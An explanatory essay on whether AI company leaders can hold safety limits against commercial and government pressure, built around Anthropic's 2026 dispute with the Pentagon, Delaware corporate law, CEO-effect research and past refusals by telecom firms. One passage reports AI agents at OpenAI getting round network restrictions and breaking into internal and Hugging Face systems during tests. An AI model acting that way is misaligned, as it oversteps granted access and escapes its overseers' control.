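# Leadership responsibility at AI companies: whether executives can hold the line against commercial and state pressure

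## What does it mean for an AI company's leader to hold the line?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and at each of them a handful of executives decide what to train, what to release and on what terms to sell it. Whether those executives can keep a safety or ethical limit under pressure became a practical question in February 2026. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, gave Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, until 27 February to drop its bans on military use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, even though officials had warned that Anthropic could lose its contract and be labelled a supply chain risk, as AP's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* reported.

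### Who decides what

A frontier AI company, or AI lab, trains frontier models, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes as the most advanced general-purpose models, trained on large datasets and put to many uses by customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are all frontier AI companies, and all four have had contracts to supply the US military. Because the models are general-purpose, a company that sells one mostly doesn't know what it will be used for, unlike a company that sells missiles. If it wants to limit those uses, it has to set a usage restriction, which is a contract term or a behaviour trained into the model that bars a customer from using the model for a named purpose.

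Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's founding certificate provides otherwise. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* spells out the consequences: the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, while shareholders must consent only to some major transactions. A chief executive therefore works with borrowed authority. Amodei could turn down a customer on a Thursday, and his board could in principle have reversed him, or replaced him, the following week. Shareholders have to go the long way round, by electing different directors, and at Anthropic even that is difficult, because an independent trust elects most of the board and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes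 on certain other matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### Four conditions

To hold the line is to keep a limit stated in advance after someone able to impose a serious cost has demanded its removal. That gives four conditions:

1. The company stated the limit before the demand came. An executive who discovers a principle halfway through a negotiation may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell that principle from a bargaining position.
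2. Somebody demanded that the company drop it. A limit that nobody wants to cross is untested.
3. Refusing carried a real cost.
4. The refusal lasted.

A stubborn executive can meet every condition in the list while defending a foolish limit. Whether a company should set limits for a government at all is a separate question.

Three hypothetical cases show which actions meet the conditions. Suppose a lab forbids the use of its model for political advertising, and a small consultancy asks for an exemption worth $5,000 a year. The lab refuses. This is consistent with its policy, but it fails the third condition because it doesn't show what the lab would do if its largest customer made the same request.

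Judged by the contract alone, the Anthropic case would be uncomfortably close to that case. The contract was worth up to $200 million, while *In its fight with the Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's valuation at $380 billion. The threat put far more money at risk because, as Kahn described it, no firm doing business with the Pentagon would have been allowed to use Anthropic's models. The designation that arrived in March was narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. The threatened cost is probably the one that counts, so long as the threat was credible, since that is the cost a leader has in view when deciding.

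In the second case, a lab publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. In it, the lab promises not to sell any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon until two outside teams have tested the model's safeguards. A rival then releases a similar model, and a large investor complains about the delay. The lab revises the framework to promise suitable external review instead, and starts selling its model before one of the teams has finished. Its spokesman can truthfully say that the company follows its framework, but the original limit is gone, so the case fails the fourth condition.

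Companies need to revise their rules, and a safeguard that made sense for one model may be pointless for the next. A fair test is whether the company would have made the same change if nobody had pressed for it and keeping the old rule had carried no disadvantage. Outsiders can only guess, based on the timing and the reasons the company gives. They also have to judge each limit separately, because a company can give up one and hold another within days. Kahn reported that Anthropic dropped a commitment from its safety framework in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline, and that one of its executives cited the speed of competitors.

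The third lab refuses to let an interior ministry use its model to score citizens for loyalty. It keeps refusing even after it loses the contract and then its permission to sell in the country. Within a month, a rival signs a contract with the ministry. The third lab has met all four conditions, but the ministry still scores its citizens. Substitution, in which a rival accepts work that another company refused, is the main reason to be careful about what "success" means.

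### Three outcomes that people confuse

One observer might call the third case a triumph of principle and another a futile gesture, even if they agree on the facts, because they have different outcomes in mind. They could be judging whether the company kept its limit, whether the leader kept their job, or whether the harm was avoided.

An executive can stay in office, a limit can stay in place, and a harm can be avoided, each without the other two. A board can dismiss a chief executive for refusing a customer and then be afraid to reverse the refusal. An executive can stay in office for years by giving up each limit as soon as it becomes hard to keep. And a harm may never happen because the customer didn't intend it, lacked the skill to cause it, or lost an election.

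The evidence differs too. Who holds the post is public record. Whether the limit survives can be hard for outsiders to see, since government contracts are often secret, but a document exists that would settle much of the question. No document would settle whether the refusal prevented harm, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was still chief executive. In November, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, described a designation still in force and a company still contesting it, so the refusal had lasted more than eight months. The third outcome, whether the refusal prevented harm, is much less clear. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right,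 there was little harm to prevent, and if he was wrong, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. By 1 May, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems.

### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure seldom comes as an ultimatum, because a large customer can move its business to a rival when its contract ends. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus that Anthropic published before its planned stock market listing, five customers supplied 25% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for the period exceeded $33 billion, so those customers averaged about $1.6 billion each. Losing one of them over a usage restriction would cost Anthropic many times what the Pentagon contract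 was worth.

Pressure from funding builds more slowly. AI labs commit to computing capacity years before they know what they will earn from it, and Anthropic's commitments come to more than $800 billion. The commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and was profitable. It can therefore get through a bad quarter, but its commitments are about six times its cash, and it can meet them only if customers keep buying or investors keep investing.

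AI researchers earn much of their pay in shares, so a decision that sharply lowers the company's valuation also takes money from people the leader cannot easily replace. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in November 2023, when they used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned for his return, and he was back in five days. Staff can also give a leader reason to resist pressure. AP judged that Amodei risked losing the trust of talented people if he gave in to the Pentagon, because many had joined Anthropic for its promises about safety.

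Rivals' releases also create pressure, but they fit the definition awkwardly because a rival demands nothing. When it puts a better model on sale, the demand to drop the limit comes from an investor, a customer, or quite possibly the company's own head of sales. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. Anthropic itself lists drifting from its mission under competitive pressure among the risks to its business.

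### State pressure

Like any big customer, a government can cancel a contract, but it also has powers that no customer has. For example, an agency can open an investigation, which takes up executives' time and unsettles investors even if it ends without a charge.

The state can compel a company to cooperate. The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to let the US government direct civilian manufacturing in wartime. Kahn traces its later uses, from protective equipment and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic to a 2023 order that made AI companies share information about their safety testing. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Act to obtain a version of Claude without restrictions. Such compulsion makes it harder to say what holding the line means. A company that fights an order through every court, loses and then complies has not kept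 its limit, though its leader may have done everything the law allows.

A government can also close markets. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, and the company switched both off for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Some analysts saw the order as a precaution against Chinese access.

Blacklisting was the government's most important instrument in the Anthropic dispute. A supply chain risk designation is a formal government finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work. Much of its effect is on third parties. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned contractors that build on Anthropic's models of possible breaches of contract and disrupted services. Contractors who read that advice may well choose another model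 to be safe, which costs Anthropic revenue.

Pentagon officials thought the supplier was the one applying pressure, by trying to dictate how the military operates. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whom Kahn quotes, best illustrated that view when he said nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. An elected government does have a claim to decide such things, which a commercial customer lacks. Courts can also strike down a government's designation, but they can't order a disappointed customer to come back.

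### Fiduciary duty and the public benefit corporation

Delaware law does not require directors to take whatever course earns shareholders the most, though many people believe it does. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, the obligation of people who manage others' property to act in the owners' interest rather than their own. In *Back to Basics*, a speech she gave as a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, Lori Will (2026) reduced this duty to two promises, to be loyal and to be careful. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith.

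An ordinary board can therefore turn away a $200 million contract on the grounds that the work would drive out staff, or that an unreliable weapon would one day bring ruinous lawsuits. But it can't refuse the contract purely for the public's sake while conceding that this will leave shareholders permanently poorer. In Will's account, a board can serve other people's interests only as a means to shareholder value.

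The rule is stricter when a company is up for sale. Directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available to shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's bid for Twitter as an example. He said that even directors who thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum would have breached their duty by rejecting such a high offer.

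The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of these for-profit companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A board like Anthropic's may therefore pursue safety for its own sake, without claiming that every refusal will be profitable.

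Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no judge there ruled on the duties of its directors until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company short of capital took convertible debt from two existing investors, whose stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% on conversion. Other shareholders sued, alleging that the directors who negotiated the deal had not properly tested the market for a better one. The judge dismissed the claims. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot aim only at the best price, even when they sell control. He also applied the statute's safe harbour, which protects a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The dispute was about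 financing, so applying the ruling to a safety decision is an inference, though the safe harbour covers any decision that involves balancing profit with other interests.

The form is weak on enforcement. The statute gives the intended beneficiaries no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $380 billion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $7.6 billion, so a listing would make a suit far easier to bring, but the investors bringing it may well be suing because safety cost them money. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, against standards that its own board chooses, and CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*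 notes that the law requires no independent audit.

The strongest objection to this kind of balancing, found in Will's speech, is that a board is accountable to no one if it can defend any decision by pointing to one interest or another. She was worried about shareholders, but the public has the same reason to worry. A board that gave up a safety limit to save a large contract could say it had weighed the mission against revenue and jobs, and the safe harbour would protect it too.

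OpenAI's certificate of incorporation goes further than the statute. CNA reports that on safety and security matters, it requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests. Anthropic told prospective investors only that its board might not resolve conflicts in their favour. If Anthropic's directors had voted in February 2026 to accept the Pentagon's terms, Delaware law would probably have protected them as well as it protected a refusal.

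## Why might critical AI decisions depend on a few leaders?

If Delaware law would have protected Anthropic's directors whichever answer they gave the Pentagon, the law can't explain why the company refused. One explanation is that Amodei was in charge, and somebody else would have signed. In a broadcast interview in November 2025, Amodei told Anderson Cooper that no one had elected him or Sam Altman, and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few people at a few companies were making such decisions (Fortune, 2025).

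The argument behind that exchange has four premises:

1. Only a few companies train the most capable models.
2. In each company, a few people decide what to train, what to release and on what terms to sell it.
3. Laws, courts and regulators don't settle those choices in time.
4. A different person in the same post would choose differently.

If all four premises are true, some of the most important decisions about AI depend on the judgement of a few people, and it matters a great deal who they are. Amodei concluded that governments should regulate the industry. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) objected that he favours the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. The premises could be true whatever his motives, but they need better support than his word because he is one of the people who hold this power.

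### Few companies, few people

A handful of labs in the United States and China dominate AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026). The cost of computing helps explain why the group is small, since very few companies can make spending commitments as large as Anthropic's.

The group's lead may not last, since a model that only a few companies can train this year could be within reach of many more later. In that case, the leaders decide when a capability arrives and who gets it first, but not whether it arrives. Those decisions would still matter a lot if the first customer were an army.

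Within a company, even senior researchers may have little say. Amodei oversaw research at OpenAI under Altman before he and six colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021, as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* recounts. He led the project that produced GPT-3, an early large language model. Yet The Decoder reported him saying that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and release. He said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to be sincere.

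Amodei now competes with the people he was criticising, so his opinion of their character deserves less weight. His account of who made the decisions is easier to believe, and it fits what happened during the Pentagon dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* that more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including senior research scientists, signed an open letter urging their leaders to follow Anthropic. They appealed to their leaders because they couldn't set the terms themselves.

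But leaders can only decide on matters that reach them. A safety framework may name the person who approves a release, yet *Who Can Say No* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release can be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. The paper gives an example from OpenAI, where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during internal training and security tests between May and July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July, so even a highly principled chief executive would have had no decision to make about it in those two months. The second premise therefore fits contracts, launches and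 pauses much better than it fits the daily technical work that leads up to them.

### Law that arrives late

When CBS News reported on Anthropic, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, which left companies and their leaders largely to police themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from US courts' handling of sentencing software to the European Union's AI Act. Rost calls the labs' voluntary commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. Rost makes this remark to justify including those commitments in the comparison, so it is an informed opinion rather than a result.

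The Pentagon dispute was over a gap in the law. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so Anthropic's usage restrictions mattered only for uses that were legal or whose legality the two sides might judge differently. Amodei gave the example of surveillance, in which AI can combine individually harmless-looking public data, such as location records, browsing histories and social ties, into a detailed portrait of any American's life. A clear statute against this practice would have made much of Anthropic's contract term redundant. Without one, the protection depended on whether a supplier insisted on it, and Anthropic had to answer by a Friday afternoon. The legal fight over the consequences was still going on in November.

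Governments can act quickly when they want to. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the character of its executives had little to do with it. So the third premise is too broad if it means that the law is always slow. It still holds where officials haven't yet acted and, in a different way, where officials themselves demand that a company drop a limit.

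People would still have to make critical decisions under new laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that any workable arrangement needs identifiable people with the authority to act. Even with a strict statute, someone at the company would have to decide whether to report a worrying test result, and someone at the regulator would have to decide whether to stop the release.

### Would somebody else have chosen differently?

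By late February 2026, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes, and xAI had also accepted some classified work. Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" clause. This looks like a natural experiment on the fourth premise, because three chief executives faced the same clause from the same customer.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is a poor test of how much leaders matter, because the companies also differed in their staff, owners and history. Their work for the military differed too. The military was using OpenAI's ChatGPT only for non-sensitive purposes, and Altman was still negotiating over classified uses. Nolan cites an Axios report that Altman told employees he would seek the same limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as Anthropic. On that evidence, two leaders with similar stated aims were in different bargaining positions.

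Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary, blamed the dispute on Amodei himself, calling him a liar with a "God complex" and accusing him of wanting personal control of the US military. If Michael was right, a new chief executive would have ended the dispute. But Amodei's cofounders and many of his staff might have insisted on the same limits, and there is no way to test what would have happened under someone else. Management researchers can partly address such questions by studying what happens when a leader changes companies or a company changes its chief executive.

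### How much chief executives matter

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least three years at two or more large US companies. Their data covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. For each policy y, such as spending on research, they estimated this equation for company i in year t:

y_it = α_t + γ_i + βX_it + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_it

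The term α_t captures whatever affected all companies that year, γ_i the company's permanent traits, and X_it its changing circumstances, such as size and cash flow. The three λ terms capture the lasting habits of chief executives, finance chiefs and other top managers, and ε_it is what remains. If a manager spent the whole period at one company, the equation can't separate the manager's habits from the company's permanent traits.

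Adding the managers raised adjusted R², the share of variation that a model accounts for after a penalty for each extra variable, by more than four percentage points on average. It rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions and from 72% to 77% for return on assets (profit as a share of what a company owns), but only from 39% to 41% for debt.

These are associations, and Bertrand and Schoar say they weren't trying to estimate what managers cause. Companies don't hire at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for a chief executive who favors takeovers, so the policy changes when the new executive arrives, but the board chose both. Similarly, a board that wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms could hire someone willing to sign them.

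A second line of research measures the CEO effect, the share of the variation in companies' yearly performance that goes with the individual chief executive rather than the calendar year, the industry or the company. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) estimates it for 1,015 US companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. The chief executive accounted for 4.1% of the variance in return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) from 1950 to 1969, 10.9% from 1970 to 1989 and 16.2% from 1990 to 2009. A multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of chief executives within companies and companies within industries, gave 8.6%, 20.3% and 26.4% for the same periods.

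Luck can produce much the same pattern. Suppose a company's profits vary around 6% purely by chance, and two chief executives run it for four years each. One may average 7% and the other 5%, and the analysis will attribute the difference to them. The luck would mostly even out over forty years, but the average chief executive serves only about four, according to a summary of this research in Carrier Management (2015).

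Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much of the measured CEO effect could be due to chance. Using data on the 1,500 largest US companies from 1993 to 2012, he found that chief executives appeared to explain 17.7% of the variance in profits. He then replaced the profits with random numbers and ran the same analysis 100 times. Chief executives still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variance on average, although they could not have influenced the numbers. He concluded that chance could account for over 70% of the effect that earlier studies had found, and that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variance could clearly be attributed to chief executives.

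Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test and attributed the result to ordinary R². That statistic can never fall when an analyst adds variables, and this kind of analysis adds one for nearly every chief executive. Their sample had 3,627 chief executives, and some of those variables will fit noise. When Quigley and Graffin used adjusted R² or a multilevel model, the effect in the random data almost vanished.

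| Analysis | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original test (2014), ordinary R² | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Replication, ordinary R² | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Replication, adjusted R² | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Replication, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

In his reply, *How much do CEOs really matter* (Fitza, 2016), Fitza maintained that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. Correcting for random noise also won't remove luck that lasts. If a rival's scandal helps a company for the same four years that one chief executive serves, the correction won't separate the executive's effect from the scandal's. Quigley et al. (2021) still saw growing evidence of a "meaningfully large" effect, but Quigley is a party to the dispute. The replication seems to refute the 70% figure as Fitza first derived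 it, but it doesn't resolve the general worry about luck.

### From profits to principles

Settling that dispute wouldn't settle the fourth premise, because profits are weak evidence about ethical choices. Suppose two chief executives run the same company one after the other and earn the same return, but the first sells surveillance software to a secret police force and the second refuses to. A study of profits would show no difference between them. Conversely, a brilliant manager and a hopeless one might earn very different returns but sign the same contract. Profits also depend on many things that no executive controls, while refusing a contract is an executive's own decision.

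Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes*, made a similar point about luck and studied corporate social responsibility instead. They used an agency's ratings of how 819 US companies treated communities, employees, customers and the environment, and of the companies' records on diversity and human rights. The sample covered 1,199 chief executives between 1993 and 2015. They compared each chief executive with the conditions that person had inherited, and found that chief executives accounted for 29.8% of the variance in the ratings, or 30.3% using a second agency's ratings. The figure was 21.2% for harmful conduct alone, which is closer to what a usage restriction is meant to prevent.

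A board might replace its chief executive and change the company's social policies at the same time, which would make the new chief executive look more influential than they were. Wernicke and colleagues therefore looked separately at 359 cases in which the previous chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired in the ordinary way. The effect was still 26.9%. This makes it less likely that boards were changing leaders in order to change policy, but doesn't rule it out, since a board can still pick a successor who shares its views.

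These figures can't be compared directly with the 16% for profits, because Wernicke and colleagues used a technique that attributes more of the variance to chief executives than other methods do. When Hambrick and Quigley applied the same technique to return on assets in 2014, chief executives accounted for 38.5% of the variance, which is more than their share for social responsibility, though the samples differed. The ratings are also a poor measure of whether a leader would refuse a demand under threat, because they add up policies and problems across ordinary years, very few of which can have included an ultimatum from a government.

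The fourth premise is also hard to test with this research, because a share of variance measures how much the people who got the job differed from one another. If every board appointed the same sort of cautious manager, the CEO effect would be close to zero, even though a very different person might have made very different choices. The low figure would then show that the appointees were alike, not that it makes no difference who holds the post.

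### The case that structure decides

Some scholars think the person at the top has little influence. Bertrand and Schoar describe the view, implicit in much of economics, that managers are perfect substitutes, so two companies with similar technology and markets make similar choices whoever runs them. Wernicke and colleagues describe theories of organisation in which inertia and the pressure to imitate other organisations leave executives little room to do what they prefer.

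On this view, an AI executive who refuses a powerful customer won't change much. The board can replace them with someone more accommodating. If the board keeps them, a rival can take the revenue, spend it on computing and build a better model. Most people who would refuse will never face the choice, because investors and directors have little reason to put someone in charge who is likely to turn down money.

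Anthropic's history gives this view some support. Amodei, one of the most safety-minded people in the industry, left a company whose leaders he distrusted and started another, which he described to CBS News as an attempt to put "bumpers or guardrails" on an experiment. Within five years the new company had become another competitor, training frontier models, selling them to the military and committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

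The events of September 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the idea that a few leaders are in control. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the general approach but thought parts of the plan still needed work. If the judgement of a few people set the pace, agreement among those four should have done much to slow it. Yet the leaders also said that none of them could slow down alone.

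Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each company can slow its own work but not the work of others, so a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Computing commitments also press companies to keep going, as do investors who bought shares expecting speed. Amodei adds that democracies will slow down only so far, because they think they need to stay ahead of China. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "this is not a story about the people," because replacing any one of the four leaders would not change these pressures.

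### Discretion at moments of crisis

Competition and capital explain trends well, but they are much less useful for predicting how a company will respond to a deadline like the Pentagon's, which was 5:01 p.m. on a Friday. A rival needs months to overtake a company that has made a costly choice. A board can dismiss a chief executive overnight, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but finding a successor who will reverse the decision and keep the staff takes longer, and whoever holds the post has to answer in the meantime.

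Outside pressures can determine a company's decision only if they favor the same choice, and for Anthropic they didn't. Refusing risked its sales to military contractors, while accepting risked the loyalty of its researchers. A leader could have defended either choice as good business, by citing the customers to accept or the staff to refuse.

Research on executives' freedom of action gives this reply modest support. In Wernicke and colleagues' data, the chief executive accounted for 32.7% of the variance in social responsibility in industries that give managers a lot of freedom, and 27.0% in industries that give them little. The gap was almost the same between companies with many spare resources and those with few. A gap of about six points is not large and, more notably, most of the effect remained where managers had little freedom. Lieberson and O'Connor (1972), as summarised by Quigley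 and Hambrick, found that leaders mattered more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. AI is certainly growing fast, but it is less clear whether its companies have resources to spare, given how far Anthropic's commitments exceed its cash.

Industry also came to explain less of the difference in companies' performance. Quigley and Hambrick found that it accounted for 38.7% of the variance in return on sales between 1950 and 1969, but only 3.7% between 1990 and 2009. This counts against the idea that companies in the same market end up alike whoever runs them. It doesn't show that leaders account for the decline in industry's share, because the unexplained share, some of which could be luck, rose from 12.3% to 44.7%, far more than the chief executive's share did.

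In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos offer a theory of why small differences between managers might produce large differences between companies. In their model, managers have limited attention and must choose where to focus it. In a complex environment, they allocate it in ways that amplify their initial differences, so slightly different expertise can lead to very different behaviour. In a simpler environment, the differences shrink.

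An AI company facing an ultimatum is surely in a complex environment. A chief executive with a research background might spend the week on whether the AI model is reliable enough to control a weapon, while one with a sales background might spend it on the wording of the contract. Amodei did argue that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Still, this is a mathematical model of expertise and doesn't account for courage.

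The claim that investors and directors filter out awkward people applies best to professional managers whom a board picks from a list. Amodei got his post by founding his company. Angelo quotes him as saying that there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people end up leading these firms. If he is right, the filter is weak at the companies the argument is about. Bertrand and Schoar also couldn't separate the habits of founders who never leave from those of their companies, so the evidence from managers who move doesn't directly apply to such founders.

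The reply works for decisions that a company can carry out alone, such as refusing a contract, insisting on a clause or delaying a launch. Such a refusal is real even if a rival then takes the work, though it may not change the outcome. The reply fails for the pace of the whole industry, which no single leader can set. In September 2026, for example, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators, who are outside testers, lasting, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Each could do that without waiting for anyone else, but neither promised to slow down on his own.

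Chief executives who have discretion won't necessarily use it on principle. One who is free to refuse the Pentagon can also give up a limit that nobody was forcing the company to drop, and then blame competition. This freedom also shrinks once the decision is made and the deadline has passed, because customers have time to find another supplier, investors can press the directors, and the directors can look for a new chief executive.

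## What happened to earlier executives who refused a government?

Executives outside the AI industry have also refused governments, with very different outcomes. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, went to prison, though perhaps not because of his refusal. Ladar Levison shut down the email service he had built. Tim Cook kept Apple's limit in place and remained chief executive. In most of these cases the government wanted customers' data rather than a product for soldiers, so the parallel with an AI company's usage restrictions is loose. But each executive had to answer before knowing whether a court would help, and then had to deal with the aftermath.

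### Qwest and the NSA

In February 2001, Nacchio visited the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* recounts that he expected to discuss a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. According to court filings described in Harper's *Qwest Another Political Prosecution* (2007), the agency also made a proposal that Qwest's lawyers considered illegal, and he turned it down. The details are redacted, but 5280's *Oral Argument Today in Joseph Nacchio Appeal* cited unnamed sources who said the agency wanted monitoring equipment on the switches that carry local calls. Nacchio's lawyer said he also refused to hand over customers' phone records that autumn, after the 11 September attacks.

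The lawyer said the government had no warrant for those records. The NSA had commercial leverage because it was a large potential customer, and Nacchio claimed that it punished Qwest by withholding lucrative contracts.

Nacchio made that claim while defending himself against criminal charges. In 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading over $52 million of share sales in April and May 2001, and the judge sentenced him to six years, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Infowarrior's *Documents*. Prosecutors said he sold because he knew Qwest's finances were precarious. He replied that he had believed his optimistic forecasts because he expected big government contracts, according to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. The lost contracts were therefore part of his explanation for the share sales and are not evidence that prosecutors charged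 him in revenge, although people often confuse the two claims.

Neither claim has been proven. The jury never heard the classified evidence, because the trial judge ruled it irrelevant and said Nacchio would have to testify to raise it. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reported that the government's papers also contradicted him. They listed Qwest among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group of companies that won an NSA computing contract in July 2001, five months after the meeting. *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (emptywheel, 2007) objected that prosecutors had written the document before Nacchio made some of the claims it supposedly refuted. Qwest could also have received a share of this contract and lost a bigger one, so the papers weaken his story but don't disprove it.

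Nacchio's appeal didn't establish whether the NSA had retaliated. In 2008 a three-judge appeals panel voted two to one to order a new trial. Judge McConnell wrote for the majority that the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness. The full court restored the conviction in 2009, and Nacchio went to prison.

The refusal itself is better supported. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest was the only big telephone company to refuse the NSA's request for call records, and that Nacchio's successor also refused after Nacchio resigned in 2002, during an investigation of the company's accounts. The refusal protected Qwest's customers, but the NSA got most of what it wanted from Qwest's rivals.

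### The telephone companies that complied

After 2001, AT&T, Verizon and others helped the NSA carry out surveillance without court orders. The government assured them in writing that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. After newspapers exposed the programme in 2005 and 2006, customers and civil liberties groups filed about 40 lawsuits. US privacy statutes set damages per person, so a loss could have cost a company with tens of millions of customers many billions of dollars.

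Congress removed that risk in July 2008. Under the FISA Amendments Act, a judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on such an assurance. The Senate passed the law by 69 votes to 28, a federal judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

The companies had a reasonable defence. An executive who receives a written assurance from the government weeks after a terrorist attack can't inspect the classified programme behind it. If courts punish the company for trusting that assurance, the next company may hesitate in a real emergency. But immunity also gave anyone who remembered Qwest less reason to refuse, because Congress might cancel a company's liability for complying with an unlawful request, but nobody would compensate it for government business lost by refusing.

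### Yahoo's secret challenge

Yahoo was already fighting a related demand when Congress passed the immunity law. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government order communications companies to help it monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo received its orders that November and refused to comply, arguing that they violated its users' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

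The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and tried to hold out until the appeal was over. The government then asked the court to fine it $250,000 a day and to double the daily rate every week. After n weeks, the total fine would have been:

F(n) = 7 × $250,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The fine would have come to about $26 million after four weeks, $446 million after eight and $7.2 billion after twelve, which was more than Yahoo's 2007 revenue. Yahoo began complying in May, and the appeal court ruled against it in August, about fourteen weeks later. Yahoo could appeal, but it couldn't afford to keep refusing until the ruling, because by then a fine on those terms would have passed $28 billion.

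Yahoo couldn't seek public support either, because the case was secret. The appeal court published a redacted opinion in 2009 that left out the company's name, and the government released most of the file only in 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made NSA surveillance a public issue. The secrecy protected Jerry Yang, the chief executive, from investors who might have objected to the fight, but it also meant that customers couldn't reward Yahoo for it.

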